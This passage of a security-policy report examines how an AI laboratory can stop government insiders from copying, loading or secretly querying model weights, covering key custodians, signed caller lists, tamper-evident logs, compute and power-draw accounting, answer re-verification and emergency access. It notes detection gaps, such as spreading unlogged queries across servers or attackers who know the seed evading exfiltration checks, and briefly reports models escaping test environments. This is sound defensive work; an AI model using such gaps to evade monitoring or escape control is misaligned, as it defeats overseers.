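But the outsiders would see only a string of characters, which would tell them that the laboratory had approved something new, as it does every few weeks, but not what the software did. The reviewers who read the source code would notice that they had never seen that version, unless the order bound them too. Rivals could also use the log to estimate how many servers the laboratory has and when it is about to launch a model. Publishing once a week would hide some of this, but it would also delay the discovery of misuse.

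A log cannot record what happens outside the system, so three custodians who secretly combined their shares on a laptop could decrypt any copy of the files they had without leaving an entry. Even if a key release were logged, the entry would come too late to prevent copying. The log is better at discouraging repeated use, since an agency that wanted to keep running its own copy would need the key released again each time the server restarted.

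### Testing the key custodian's access

Testers should use the custodian's real account on a decoy model with a sample key. They should first request the key with only the custodian's approval, then try to edit the policy, change the key's labels, lower the number of required approvals, add an administrator, restore last month's settings and export the key. The system should refuse every attempt and report it to the other custodians. If any edit succeeds, the laboratory should grade all four abilities as if the custodian could read the weights.

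The laboratory should also get a full list of the people and programs that can change the policy, both from the system and from the cloud company if there is one. Support staff, backup software and forgotten service accounts often have this right by accident.

Next, the government's custodians hand over all their shares to a tester, who tries to unlock the sample key with them and should fail. On another day, the custodians refuse to take part, and the laboratory tries to approve a new image, restore the backup key and restart the decoy without them. If it cannot, the government has an unintended veto.

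The laboratory's lawyers can test a custodian by sending them a realistic but fake order to release a share, without telling anyone that it is a drill. The custodian passes by contacting a lawyer and, if the order allows it, the other custodians. Such drills cannot confirm the 5 per cent figure. If all five custodians passed one drill each, the true rate of improper cooperation could still be as high as 45 per cent, and 59 drills without a failure would be needed to support a rate of 5 per cent or less. Custodians who know that drills happen may also behave better in them than they would with a real order, or may dismiss a real order as a drill.

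## Controlling and recording queries to a running model

Even if nobody can copy the weights or start another copy of the model, an official can still use it by getting one of the 200 running servers to accept a request. The remaining safeguards are a check on who sent the request and a record of the model's responses.

### From a person to an answer

A request from an engineer at the laboratory normally goes through four steps:

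1. The engineer signs in to the identity system, the service that lists the laboratory's users and what each may do.
2. The identity system finds the engineer in the group of approved model users. It issues an access token containing the engineer's name, the group and an expiry time, and signs it with a secret signing key.
3. The engineer's program sends the request and the token to the inference software.
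4. The inference software checks the signature, the expiry time and the group, and then runs the model.

The inference software accepts anyone with a valid token, so the people who administer the identity system decide who can use the model. None of the six government roles includes administering that system, but intruders often use stolen accounts, so defenders have good reasons to ask for parts of that job.

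| Right in the identity system | Why a defender might want it | How it leads to an answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Create accounts | Let new analysts into the monitoring console | Create a user in the approved group |
| Edit groups | Remove a suspicious user | Add oneself |
| Reset passwords | Lock an intruder out of a stolen account | Sign in as the account's owner |
| Register sign-in devices | Replace a device that an intruder may control | Register one's own device under another person's name |
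| Back up the system | Restore it after an attack | Take the signing key from the backup and make tokens for any user |

For convenience, the laboratory could also give away control over who can use the model. Organisations often let a partner's staff sign in with the accounts their employer issued. If the laboratory did this for an agency, administrators at the agency's headquarters would decide who counted as an analyst, and one wrong group setting could give all those analysts access to the model.

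Someone with any of these rights can query the model on their own, so the grade is "detectable" at best. If they sign in as a colleague, the laboratory may find the query but blame the wrong person.

### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, hackers used forged tokens to read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. The board, a group of government and private experts who investigated major cyber incidents, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which ran the email service.

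The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft meant to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alarm for keys that were too old.

The key should have worked only for consumer email. But Microsoft listed its consumer and business signing keys in one place and did not properly update the software that had to tell them apart. The business email service therefore accepted the hackers' tokens, which gave the hackers access to essentially any account on it.

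They used this access against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, Congressman Don Bacon, and State Department staff who were preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

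Security staff at the State Department noticed the intrusion, but Microsoft did not. On June 15 the staff saw unusual access to the department's mail systems, and the next day an alert they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert searched a log of every program that opened items in a mailbox and flagged unusual ones. It had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. The log came only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft switched the log on for the Commerce Department when the department learned that it was a victim, but the log had no record of earlier activity.

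Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. On June 26 it realised that its identity system had never issued the tokens.

Nobody has explained in public how the hackers got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs that might have shown what happened. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails. It then found no evidence that any such file contained the key, and told the board so in November, but did not correct its public account until March 2024.

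The Storm-0558 case shows how much access one signing key can give an attacker, though the hackers were outsiders, so it does not show how often administrators misuse identity systems. The forged tokens bypassed the identity system, but American investigators who recreated the attack concluded that the hackers could not have read the mail without leaving entries in the mailbox log. The laboratory should therefore record requests in the software that answers them.

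### Deciding who may call the model

If the enclave checks callers against its own signed list, whoever signs the list decides who may use the model, instead of the identity system's administrators. If one administrator can sign it alone, that person can add anyone.

The laboratory could instead build its own public key and those of two outside bodies into the approved image. The enclave would accept a new caller only if the laboratory and at least one outside body had signed the change. One signature would be enough to remove a caller, so the laboratory could cut off an intruder at once. The agency would get a copy of each change and could object, but its signature would not count towards adding anyone.

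With 500 approved callers and a turnover of 5 per cent a month, the signers would have about 25 additions to check each month, which is manageable. But they would see only a name and a key, so an official could be listed as a new employee. The signers could ask for proof of employment and phone some of the new people, but a laboratory could probably still deceive them.

Each caller should also have a hardware-bound credential. The caller's private key stays inside a small device or a computer's security chip, which signs every request. A copied token is then useless, even if it was taken from network equipment that decrypts traffic. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends binding tokens to particular requests or sessions for the same reason. It reports that AWS has customers sign each request with a signature that authorises only that one action. An employee can still lend the device to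 an official, but cannot use it in the meantime, so lending it is less convenient than sharing a password.

Many requests come from programs that run overnight unattended. Anyone who administers the computer running such a program could add queries of their own, which would carry a valid signature. These programs should therefore run in their own enclaves, with their fingerprints on the list of callers.

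The laboratory still needs ordinary tokens for less sensitive systems, such as the monitoring console. The board found that Google keeps a database of the credentials it issues so that it can reject forgeries. The board recommends replacing signing keys automatically, perhaps monthly, and limiting what each key can open. The safest way for the laboratory to apply that limit is to give government staff a separate identity system whose tokens the inference software never accepts.

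Government staff do not need to administer either system. They can read the sign-in records and ask a laboratory employee to act. The incident responder might need the right to disable accounts in an emergency, but not to create them, reset their passwords or turn them back on. With these measures, the ratings for querying the model and granting access both rise to "needs a second party".

### Records that nobody can alter unnoticed

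A second party can be deceived or persuaded, so the laboratory also needs a record of every request. Each entry could contain the time, the caller's public key, the model version, the number of tokens and a fingerprint of the request and answer.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 400, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 401. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry. Someone who controls the machine holding the log could do this quickly, so other people need to keep evidence of what the log used to contain.

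Every minute, the log could send its latest fingerprint to the laboratory, the log auditor and an outside body. The fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so each would receive about 46 kilobytes a day. If someone later changed, removed or reordered entries, the log's fingerprints would no longer match theirs, which would prove the tampering. It would not restore the original entries, so at least two parties should also keep full copies.

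Log entries should not contain the text of requests and answers, because an auditor who could read the answers would have some use of the model without sending any requests. NVIDIA warns that its confidential computing design does not protect against an application that logs this text. Even a fingerprint of the text can reveal a short request, because the auditor can calculate the fingerprints of likely questions and compare them. The laboratory can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each fingerprint.

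The laboratory should also keep the log for a long time. Microsoft kept some logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier than the company first reported. The board recommends keeping records of key use for at least two years after a key expires, and some kinds of log for at least ten years. If the laboratory's model gave 10.8 million answers a day and each log entry took 200 bytes, ten years of entries would fill about 8 terabytes, which is cheap to store.

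### Gaps in the records

A tamper-evident log protects only the entries it receives. If an official finds a way to get an answer without creating an entry, the log will show no sign of it. The enclave should therefore hold back each answer until two separate machines confirm that they have stored the entry for it. It should also number the entries so that a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence.

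This rule also deals with defenders who can switch logging off, because the model stops answering when the log stops. However, whoever runs the log machines can now shut down the service. Staff will be tempted to bypass the rule during an outage, so the laboratory needs a spare log machine that no government employee administers.

Another safeguard is to record traffic from the network cables, outside the software that might be compromised. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that does this, meant for checking compliance with future treaties. It taps every cable leaving a data centre and gives the inspector fingerprints of the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. Optical splitters let the operator see everything the inspector receives and confirm that it is only fingerprints. The inspector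 later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for checks in a secure facility. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would not detect an analyst who read the answers on a screen inside the building, so the laboratory would have to tap the boundary of the weight enclave instead.

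Random checks are also much less likely to detect small-scale use. An official who asked 100 questions a day would account for about one answer in 108,000. The laboratory would have to check about 320,000 answers a day to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the official's on the same day. If the official kept going for a month, about 11,000 checks a day would give the same chance of finding at least one by the end of the month.

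Some records may be too secret for an outside reader. If an agency is allowed to use the model for classified work, the reader may see a caller active at two in the morning and be unable to judge whether that is proper. The laboratory could give such work its own callers and an agreed daily allowance, and the reader could check those callers' daily totals against it.

A log also reveals misuse only after the official has the answer, and a single answer describing a flaw in a foreign network may be all the official wanted. The enclave can limit the loss by giving every caller a daily quota, which helps most against distillation because distillation requires a great many answers.

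### Who should read the records

In the hypothetical laboratory, the log auditor works for the government, which is useful for finding foreign intruders. The NSA and CISA both helped the State Department investigate Storm-0558, and much of that work involved reading records. But the same auditor would have to report queries by other officials. A superior could say that a caller was authorised for secret reasons, and the auditor might have no grounds to doubt it.

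The Storm-0558 intrusion gives some support for having an outsider read the logs. The State Department, whose emails were being stolen, discovered the intrusion, while Microsoft, whose system had failed, missed it and left a mistaken explanation in public for six months. An auditor within the same government can still be effective. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, criticised the NSA's control of its administrators, though the public version of that audit omits the most important figures.

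The laboratory should therefore give the same records to the government's auditor, a laboratory employee and a reader from outside both organisations. Any of them should be able to raise an alarm without the others' consent. The outside reader matters most if the laboratory's executives have secretly agreed to let the agency use the model.

### Comparing the log with the computers' work

The laboratory can look for unrecorded queries by comparing the log with how much work its accelerators have done. If the model produces 50,000 tokens per second across all its servers, unrecorded use of 0.5 per cent would be 21.6 million tokens a day, enough for 54,000 answers of 300 words. The log and the accelerators' work never match exactly, because of test runs, cancelled requests and calculations that a server repeats after an error, so a difference of 0.5 per cent could easily go unnoticed.

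The laboratory would do better to compare each server's activity with its own log. One server out of 200 does 0.5 per cent of the work, which could be missed in a combined total, but a server running only unrecorded queries would be obvious if its log showed it idle. Spreading the same queries over all 200 servers would hide them much better.

Averaging the daily difference over time also helps. If it varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, its 30-day average varies by only about 0.09 per cent. Steady unrecorded use of 0.5 per cent would then be detectable, as long as the laboratory knew the normal difference from a period without misuse. But the official who asks 100 questions a day uses about 0.001 per cent of the total, and averaging would take roughly 800 years to reduce the variation to that size.

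Scher and Thiergart describe a more general version called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a checker re-runs some of the work, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This suits a search for large training runs, which use many chip-hours, better than a search for a few hundred questions, which use almost none. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor all use of a model, because the checker has to know about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre and watching it closely, which is the invented laboratory's situation.

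No software on the server can falsify electrical measurements, but they are imprecise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could miss on an NVIDIA A100 accelerator. Energy use depends heavily on the number format and the data, so a dishonest operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. In the worst case, the hidden work could be 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. A schedule they constructed hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the most favourable conditions, which include re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

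The 5.9 per cent figure is almost 12 times the 0.5 per cent in the example. The calculation assumes an operator who controls everything on the machine, whereas the laboratory in the example runs its own servers and only wants to detect added work. It might do better than 5.9 per cent, but probably not well enough to notice the work added by one official.

Electrical measurements are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to one accelerator's power supply and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This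 method could catch someone using the laboratory's accelerators to train an imitation of the model. But Kimpson did not test whether it could detect extra inference, which would look almost the same as permitted inference.

The detector can also fail without any sign. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms. Government staff should therefore not make the reference recordings.

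The most precise comparison uses the software inside the enclave, which can count every token it generates and sign the total each hour. That total should exactly equal the sum of the token counts in the log, so a mismatch would reveal even one missing answer. This works only if the server is running the approved software, so the electrical measurements are still useful as a rough check on whether it is running something else.

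### Checking a recorded answer

An official might also hide a query by recording a false entry, such as a harmless question in place of the real one. The laboratory can look for this by rerunning the recorded request with the same random numbers, as it can to find weights hidden in answers. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a checker with the same model, seed and request can work out which tokens the model should have chosen.

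The results do not match perfectly, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions varies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one request gave 80 different answers, even with random choice turned off. In the paper's own experiments, however, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the seed was the same. Its method measures how far each mismatched token was from the expected one and averages this over many tokens.

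| Difference from the approved set-up | Tokens needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | About 300 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Lower precision in the model's working memory | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | A few thousand on matching hardware; on mixed hardware, the standard method failed for one model |

Karvonen and colleagues did not test false requests, but a false request should be at least as easy to detect as a wrong seed, because most of the answer would make no sense as a reply to it. One 300-word answer, about 400 tokens, might therefore be enough to detect one. Checking an answer is also three to five times as fast as generating it, because the checker can process the whole answer at once.

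A checker that raises too many false alarms is of little use, and research on false-alarm rates has changed quickly. Rinberg and colleagues, whose system for finding hidden weights uses the same kind of check, report a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent in one place and of 0.01 per cent in another. If the lower rate applied to each token, the hypothetical laboratory would still get about 432,000 false alarms a day.

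Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token that this system classed as dangerous. The rule raised an alarm for nearly every harmless series of 250 answers and missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so the rule may be a harsh interpretation of their method.

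Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up evidence over many answers, giving more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. Harmless mismatches appear in 41 to 87 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Their method has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as the traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set it up. It caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It missed some attackers who knew the seed and hid very little in each answer, and on one of the four models it caught none of the attackers who knew the seed.

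Mathematical proofs that a machine ran a particular model would avoid these errors, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-word answer would take 12 days.

All of these methods examine recorded answers, so they make it hard to disguise a query in the log but cannot reveal one that was never logged.

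### Testing the log auditor and the records

Testers should first use the accounts of all six government roles to create a user, join the approved group, reset a password, register a device and copy a backup of the identity system. They should then send three requests to a decoy model, one with a forged token, one with a token copied from another computer, and one with a valid token from the government staff's identity system. The decoy should reject all three.

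Next, they attack the log by deleting one entry, altering another and restoring last week's copy, and they time how long the holders of the fingerprints take to notice. When they switch off the log machines, the decoy should stop answering. They also ask the log auditor to try to work out the text of a short request from its entry, which should be impossible.

The laboratory tests how much unrecorded use the comparisons can detect by running a known amount of it on a few real servers, starting at 5 per cent of their work and reducing it until nobody notices. The smallest amount that staff reliably find is the detection limit the laboratory can claim.

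The last test checks whether the auditor will report requests that seem to come from its own agency. A laboratory employee sends 100 requests a day for a week through a caller whose log entries appear to belong to that agency. The auditor passes by reporting them to the laboratory. If only the outside reader reports them, the auditor has either missed them or protected the agency, and the laboratory should not rely on that auditor.

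## Responding to a break-in

The barriers described so far suit normal operations, when the laboratory can take two days to change a key policy or a week to test a new program. During a break-in, nobody knows which accounts and machines the intruder controls, and investigators want immediate access to things those barriers withhold. They ask for the contents of memory, because some malware is never written to disk, and for administrator rights on many machines, because the intruder may have moved between them. An emergency is therefore when a laboratory is most likely to give a government responder more access than it intended.

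How quickly a laboratory needs to respond to a break-in depends largely on its limit on outbound data. On a 10-gigabit link, a thief could copy the weights in 13 minutes, so waiting half an hour for a second approver could lose the model. At 100 kilobits per second, the thief could copy only about 22 megabytes in that half hour, or one part in 6,400 of the compressed weights, so the laboratory can wait for a second approver even at night. An intruder who wants only the model's answers could still take more than 5 million tokens in that time, but the laboratory can stop this by removing the caller from the approved list.

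### The first 24 hours

Suppose that at 02:10 the monitoring agent on one of the fictional laboratory's 200 inference servers reports that an unapproved program tried to start. The network analyst sees the same server contacting a machine it has never contacted before. The table lists what the government's incident responder might ask for over the next day.

| Time | Decision | Access the responder asks for | Abilities it would give | Narrower way |
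|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:15 | Isolate the server | Cut its network connections | None | Give this right in advance |
| 02:40 | Lock a stolen account | Rights in the identity system | Querying, if they include resetting passwords | Allow only disabling accounts |
| 03:30 | Find out what ran | A copy of the server's memory | Copying, on an ordinary server | An approved tool reports fingerprints of what is in memory |
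| 05:00 | Check the other 199 servers | Administrator rights on all of them | All four | An employee searches for the program's fingerprint |
| 09:00 | Study the malware | Run the agency's own tool on the server | All four | Send the agency a sample |
| 13:00 | Decide whether the key is safe | An account on the key management system | All four, if it can edit the policy | A copy of the release records |
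| 18:00 | Replace the data key | Decrypt and re-encrypt the weights | Copying | Employees do this inside an enclave |
| 22:00 | Restart the service | Start the approved image | Loading | An employee approves each named server |

The early steps follow ordinary practice. Antipov, in *Первые 24 часа после инцидента* ("The first 24 hours after an incident"), advises responders to record who did what, disconnect affected machines from the network without switching them off, and save logs before the systems overwrite them.

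Leaving the server on preserves the evidence in its memory but also keeps the decrypted weights there. The cheap physical attacks on enclaves require a brief visit to a running server and control of its software, and an emergency could give the agency's staff a reason to ask for both. A laboratory employee should guard the server until the laboratory switches it off.

The request at 03:30 is also harder to handle than it looks, because a copy of memory can include the data key. A terabyte of weights would be conspicuous in the copy, but the key takes up only 32 bytes, or 64 characters on a screen. If the responder has the key and the hardware inspector has kept a used disk of encrypted weights, together they can decrypt the weights. An enclave prevents this, but the responder can't see an intruder inside it.

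During a break-in, the agency may refuse to show the laboratory its tool because the tool is classified. The laboratory should then refuse to run it on any machine that holds weights or keys, even though the tool might be the fastest way to identify the intruder.

### Five ways to let responders help

The laboratory can choose among several arrangements, or use different ones for different machines.

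| Arrangement | Grade during the emergency | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff advise while laboratory staff type | Needs a second party, if the typist understands the commands | Slow, and needs skilled engineers at any hour |
| Government staff type under supervision | Detectable | A harmful command can finish before the supervisor reacts |
| Government staff get rights that expire | Detectable | Expiry does not undo what they did |
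| Government staff study machines after a wipe | Blocked, if the wipe is complete | The wipe destroys evidence |
| Government staff can stop the model but not start it | Needs a second party | The agency gains a veto |

Supervision is weak because one line in a settings file can be enough to grant access. The laboratory can strengthen it by routing the session through a separate machine that holds each command until an employee approves it. The responder then can't run any command alone, just as if an employee were typing.

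### Microsoft's digital escorts

Both arrangements depend on an employee who can tell a harmful command from a useful one. Microsoft ran a large version of the typing arrangement for nearly a decade, and in July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica described how it worked.

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, as go-betweens. To make a repair, an engineer in China would meet an escort on a video call and send commands, which the escort pasted into the Pentagon's cloud system.

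At one contractor, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor advertised the job at pay starting from $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as a bonus. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He said the arrangement could not prevent harm but provided "a recording and a witness".

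The Pentagon's IT agency defended the arrangement much as a laboratory might. According to ProPublica, the agency said the experts had no hands-on access and only advised the authorised administrators who carried out the work. Microsoft said it trained the escorts and reviewed requests internally, and a former vice president of the company called the remaining risk minimal because audit logs could reveal problems.

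ProPublica did not find that anyone had used the system for an attack, and said it was difficult to know, so the case is evidence of a weak barrier but not of a theft. By Erickson's own description, when an escort cannot judge the commands, the barrier drops from "needs a second party" to "detectable".

Several things changed after the report:

- In July 2025 Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud systems.
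- In August the defence secretary announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft and an investigation, according to ProPublica.
- In September the Pentagon issued new rules, described in Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned, and logs must identify both people and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.
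- In December President Trump signed a defence law that bars engineers in China and other adversarial countries from this work, as Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, reported.

The September rules still allow escorts for engineers from other countries, so the Pentagon tried to repair the arrangement as well as narrow it.

The hypothetical laboratory would start with better supervisors than Microsoft did, because its engineers built the servers. But an agency's responders probably know far more about intrusions, and a tired engineer may defer to them. The person typing the responders' commands should therefore be someone who runs those servers every day, and should explain each command aloud before running it and refuse any script that nobody at the laboratory has read. An AI model on a separate machine could help by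 explaining a long script in seconds, as long as the engineer makes the decision. The laboratory should also limit what the responders see on the screen, since even a harmless command could display a key.

### Rights that expire

Having an employee type for the responder can be too slow if the intruder is moving between dozens of machines. The laboratory could instead give the responder administrator rights for, say, four hours. Two employees sign a certificate that names the responder, the machines and the end time. The responder logs in through a gateway, which refuses the certificate after that time and cuts any session still open, so nobody has to remember to remove the rights. Extending the access requires two new signatures.

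The gateway must keep the time itself. If each server checked the certificate against its own clock, a responder with administrator rights could set the clock back and keep using an expired certificate.

The certificate's expiry does much less to prevent copying. A copy takes 13 minutes, so in four hours a responder could copy the weights 18 times to another machine inside the building. The responder could also create a second account, add a login key or schedule a program to run the following week, any of which would outlast the certificate. The laboratory should therefore grant such rights only on machines without readable weights, and rebuild every machine on which a responder used them.

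If the break-in was in an enclave, it is safer to reproduce the attack elsewhere. An employee starts the same image with dummy weights, turns on debug mode and replays the suspicious request while the responder watches everything in memory. This works if the intruder got in through a request that the laboratory has kept, unless the attack depended on something that has since changed or the intruder erased the evidence.

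### Studying machines after a wipe

The agency may want to take the infected server, or a copy of its disk, to its own laboratory. Employees should first treat it like a server going for repair, except that they should delete only the weights and keys. The rest of the disk might include the malware, the logs and the settings the intruder changed, none of which helps anyone run the model.

Switching the server off destroys malware that exists only in its memory. An employee could first copy the memory and remove the weights and the data key from the copy, but programs often leave copies of a key in unexpected places. Replacing the data key would make the copy safe only if no files encrypted with the old key survived. The laboratory can rarely be sure of that, so it should almost never hand over memory from an ordinary inference server.

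### A right to stop the model

Letting government responders disconnect a server or switch it off does not let them read the weights, start another copy of the model or get answers from it. This makes shutdown the easiest emergency power to hand over, and it is often the most urgent one.

Letting responders shut down servers does give the agency a veto over the laboratory's work. A responder could switch off all 200 servers on suspicion and then advise against restarting them for weeks. The government's dispute with Anthropic makes this risk plausible. In August 2026 a federal judge found its actions against the company "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A week later the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, as reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic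 faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). A shutdown would take effect long before any court could rule on it.

The laboratory can limit the veto by letting a responder acting alone disconnect up to 20 servers for 24 hours. Disconnecting more servers, or for longer, would need an employee's agreement, and the laboratory could restart the servers afterwards without the agency's help. The drawback is that an employee who can stop the whole service must be on duty at all times, in case the intruder is on all 200 servers.

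A full restart also creates a risk because it produces 200 requests for the key in a day. An employee hurrying to restore the service might approve one more, for a server that someone from the agency has just set up. Employees should therefore approve restarts only for servers on a list they made before the incident.

Legislators are also considering shutdown powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes proposals from California and Congress in November 2026, none of which was law at the time. It points out that authorising a shutdown is easier than specifying what evidence justifies one and who may act on it. The same is true of a laboratory's agreement with an agency, which should specify both in advance.

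### Government responders on other people's systems

The American military has a long-running programme for hunting intruders on networks it does not own. In "hunt forward" missions, teams from U.S. Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force go to a foreign country at its request. They sit beside the host's staff and look for malware, weaknesses and signs of intruders. The command's *Cyber 101* describes the missions as strictly defensive. A joint mission with CISA in 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, found eight files that the command attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

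U.S. Cyber Command (2026) counted more than 55 deployments to 27 countries since 2018. MeriTalk (2024) had already reported more than 60 deployments to 28 countries, citing the force's commander, so the total is unclear. Either way, many governments seem to consider the help worth the risk of letting another country's military look at their networks.

The missions are a useful model for the request at 09:00. Task & Purpose reported that the teams have taken malware samples home with the host's approval and shared them with other agencies and companies. A laboratory could agree to the same, provided its employees check that each sample is actually malware.

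The precedent is weaker evidence on whether government staff can be prevented from running the models. Cyber Command does not explain what rights its teams get on the host's machines or whether the hosts check that those rights end. It also says that the missions serve American defence by revealing adversaries' methods, so the helper benefits too. And a foreign government can send a team home, but a company may find it harder to dismiss its own government's staff during a crisis.

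In another case, the FBI acted on private servers without the owners' consent. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email program, and left web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an outsider control a server remotely. Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March. In April the Justice Department (2021) announced that a court had authorised the FBI to copy and delete the remaining shells left by one early hacking group.

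The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only that shell's file. The FBI did not repair the flaw or look for other malware. It tried to notify the servers' owners afterwards, usually by email. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* stressed that the FBI had acted without informing the owners or getting their consent.

The operation was narrow, had a judge's approval and probably protected many owners who could not help themselves. But the FBI used the hackers' means of remote control, and no technical barrier limited it to deleting one file. By the standard applied to the laboratory, doing anything more was only "forbidden". The case also shows that a back door left by a foreign intruder can be used by anyone who finds it. When the laboratory discovers one, it should close it, or at least disconnect the server, before inviting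 anybody in.

### Official guidance

In October 2026 the American government published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. It followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations. The guidance covers incidents in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed. It excludes actions directed by an outside attacker, so it does not cover a foreign state's break-in.

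Some of the advice also applies to a break-in. The agencies tell developers to build ways to stop a system quickly and to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights or running a model unmonitored, which an intruder and an escaped model would both need. Companies should also work with independent outside auditors, and their executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The advice on executives supports keeping the power to restart inside the company.

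The guidance helps less with deciding who should hold emergency access. Only one of its ten headings, "Notify Government", mentions the government. Officials are still working out the government's role. The White House's AI task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing how laboratories report breaches (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A company in Anthropic's position might hesitate to report a break-in promptly to an official who still calls the company a security risk.

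NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems but lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers and others as future work. Gekker and colleagues reported that experts ranked playbooks for AI incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, but someone still has to write them. For now, a laboratory would have to settle emergency access in its own agreement with the agency.

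### Rehearsing the emergency

A laboratory should practise its response plan before a break-in. When CISA responded to a break-in at another federal agency, it found that the agency had never tested its plan. Government and industry have rehearsed AI incidents together, but the main aims in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* are sharing information and improving response plans. The invented laboratory's rehearsal must also confirm that the responder has no access left when the rehearsal ends.

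The laboratory first records every account, login key, approved image, approved caller, scheduled program and connected device. A tester then attacks the decoy server at night without warning most of the staff. The responder receives the emergency rights and works through the requests in the 24-hour table.

A second tester plays a dishonest responder and leaves ten things behind, such as a new account, an extra login key, a program scheduled to run the following week, an old image put back on the approved list and a copy of the sample key. The people who clean up do not know what the ten are. After the rights expire, they make a second record and account for every difference from the first. The tester then tries to use each of the ten, and the laboratory fails if any of them still works.

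A laboratory that rebuilds every affected machine from approved software will probably do better than one that searches for leftovers, because a search has to find all ten. But rebuilding cannot remove the accounts, the approved lists or the copied key, which are outside those machines. The laboratory also has to check the accounts and lists against its records and replace the key.

During the same rehearsal, the responder should give the typist a script with a harmless name and one instruction that nobody asked for. If the typist runs it, the advising arrangement has the same flaw as Microsoft's escorts. The responder should also shut down the decoy and try to restart it without an employee, which should fail. Employees should then restart it without the agency. Finally, someone should set the decoy's clock back a day and try the expired certificate again.

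The laboratory should make the same two records for any real emergency, one before and one after. It may not have time to make the first once an attack begins, so it needs to make a new one every day.
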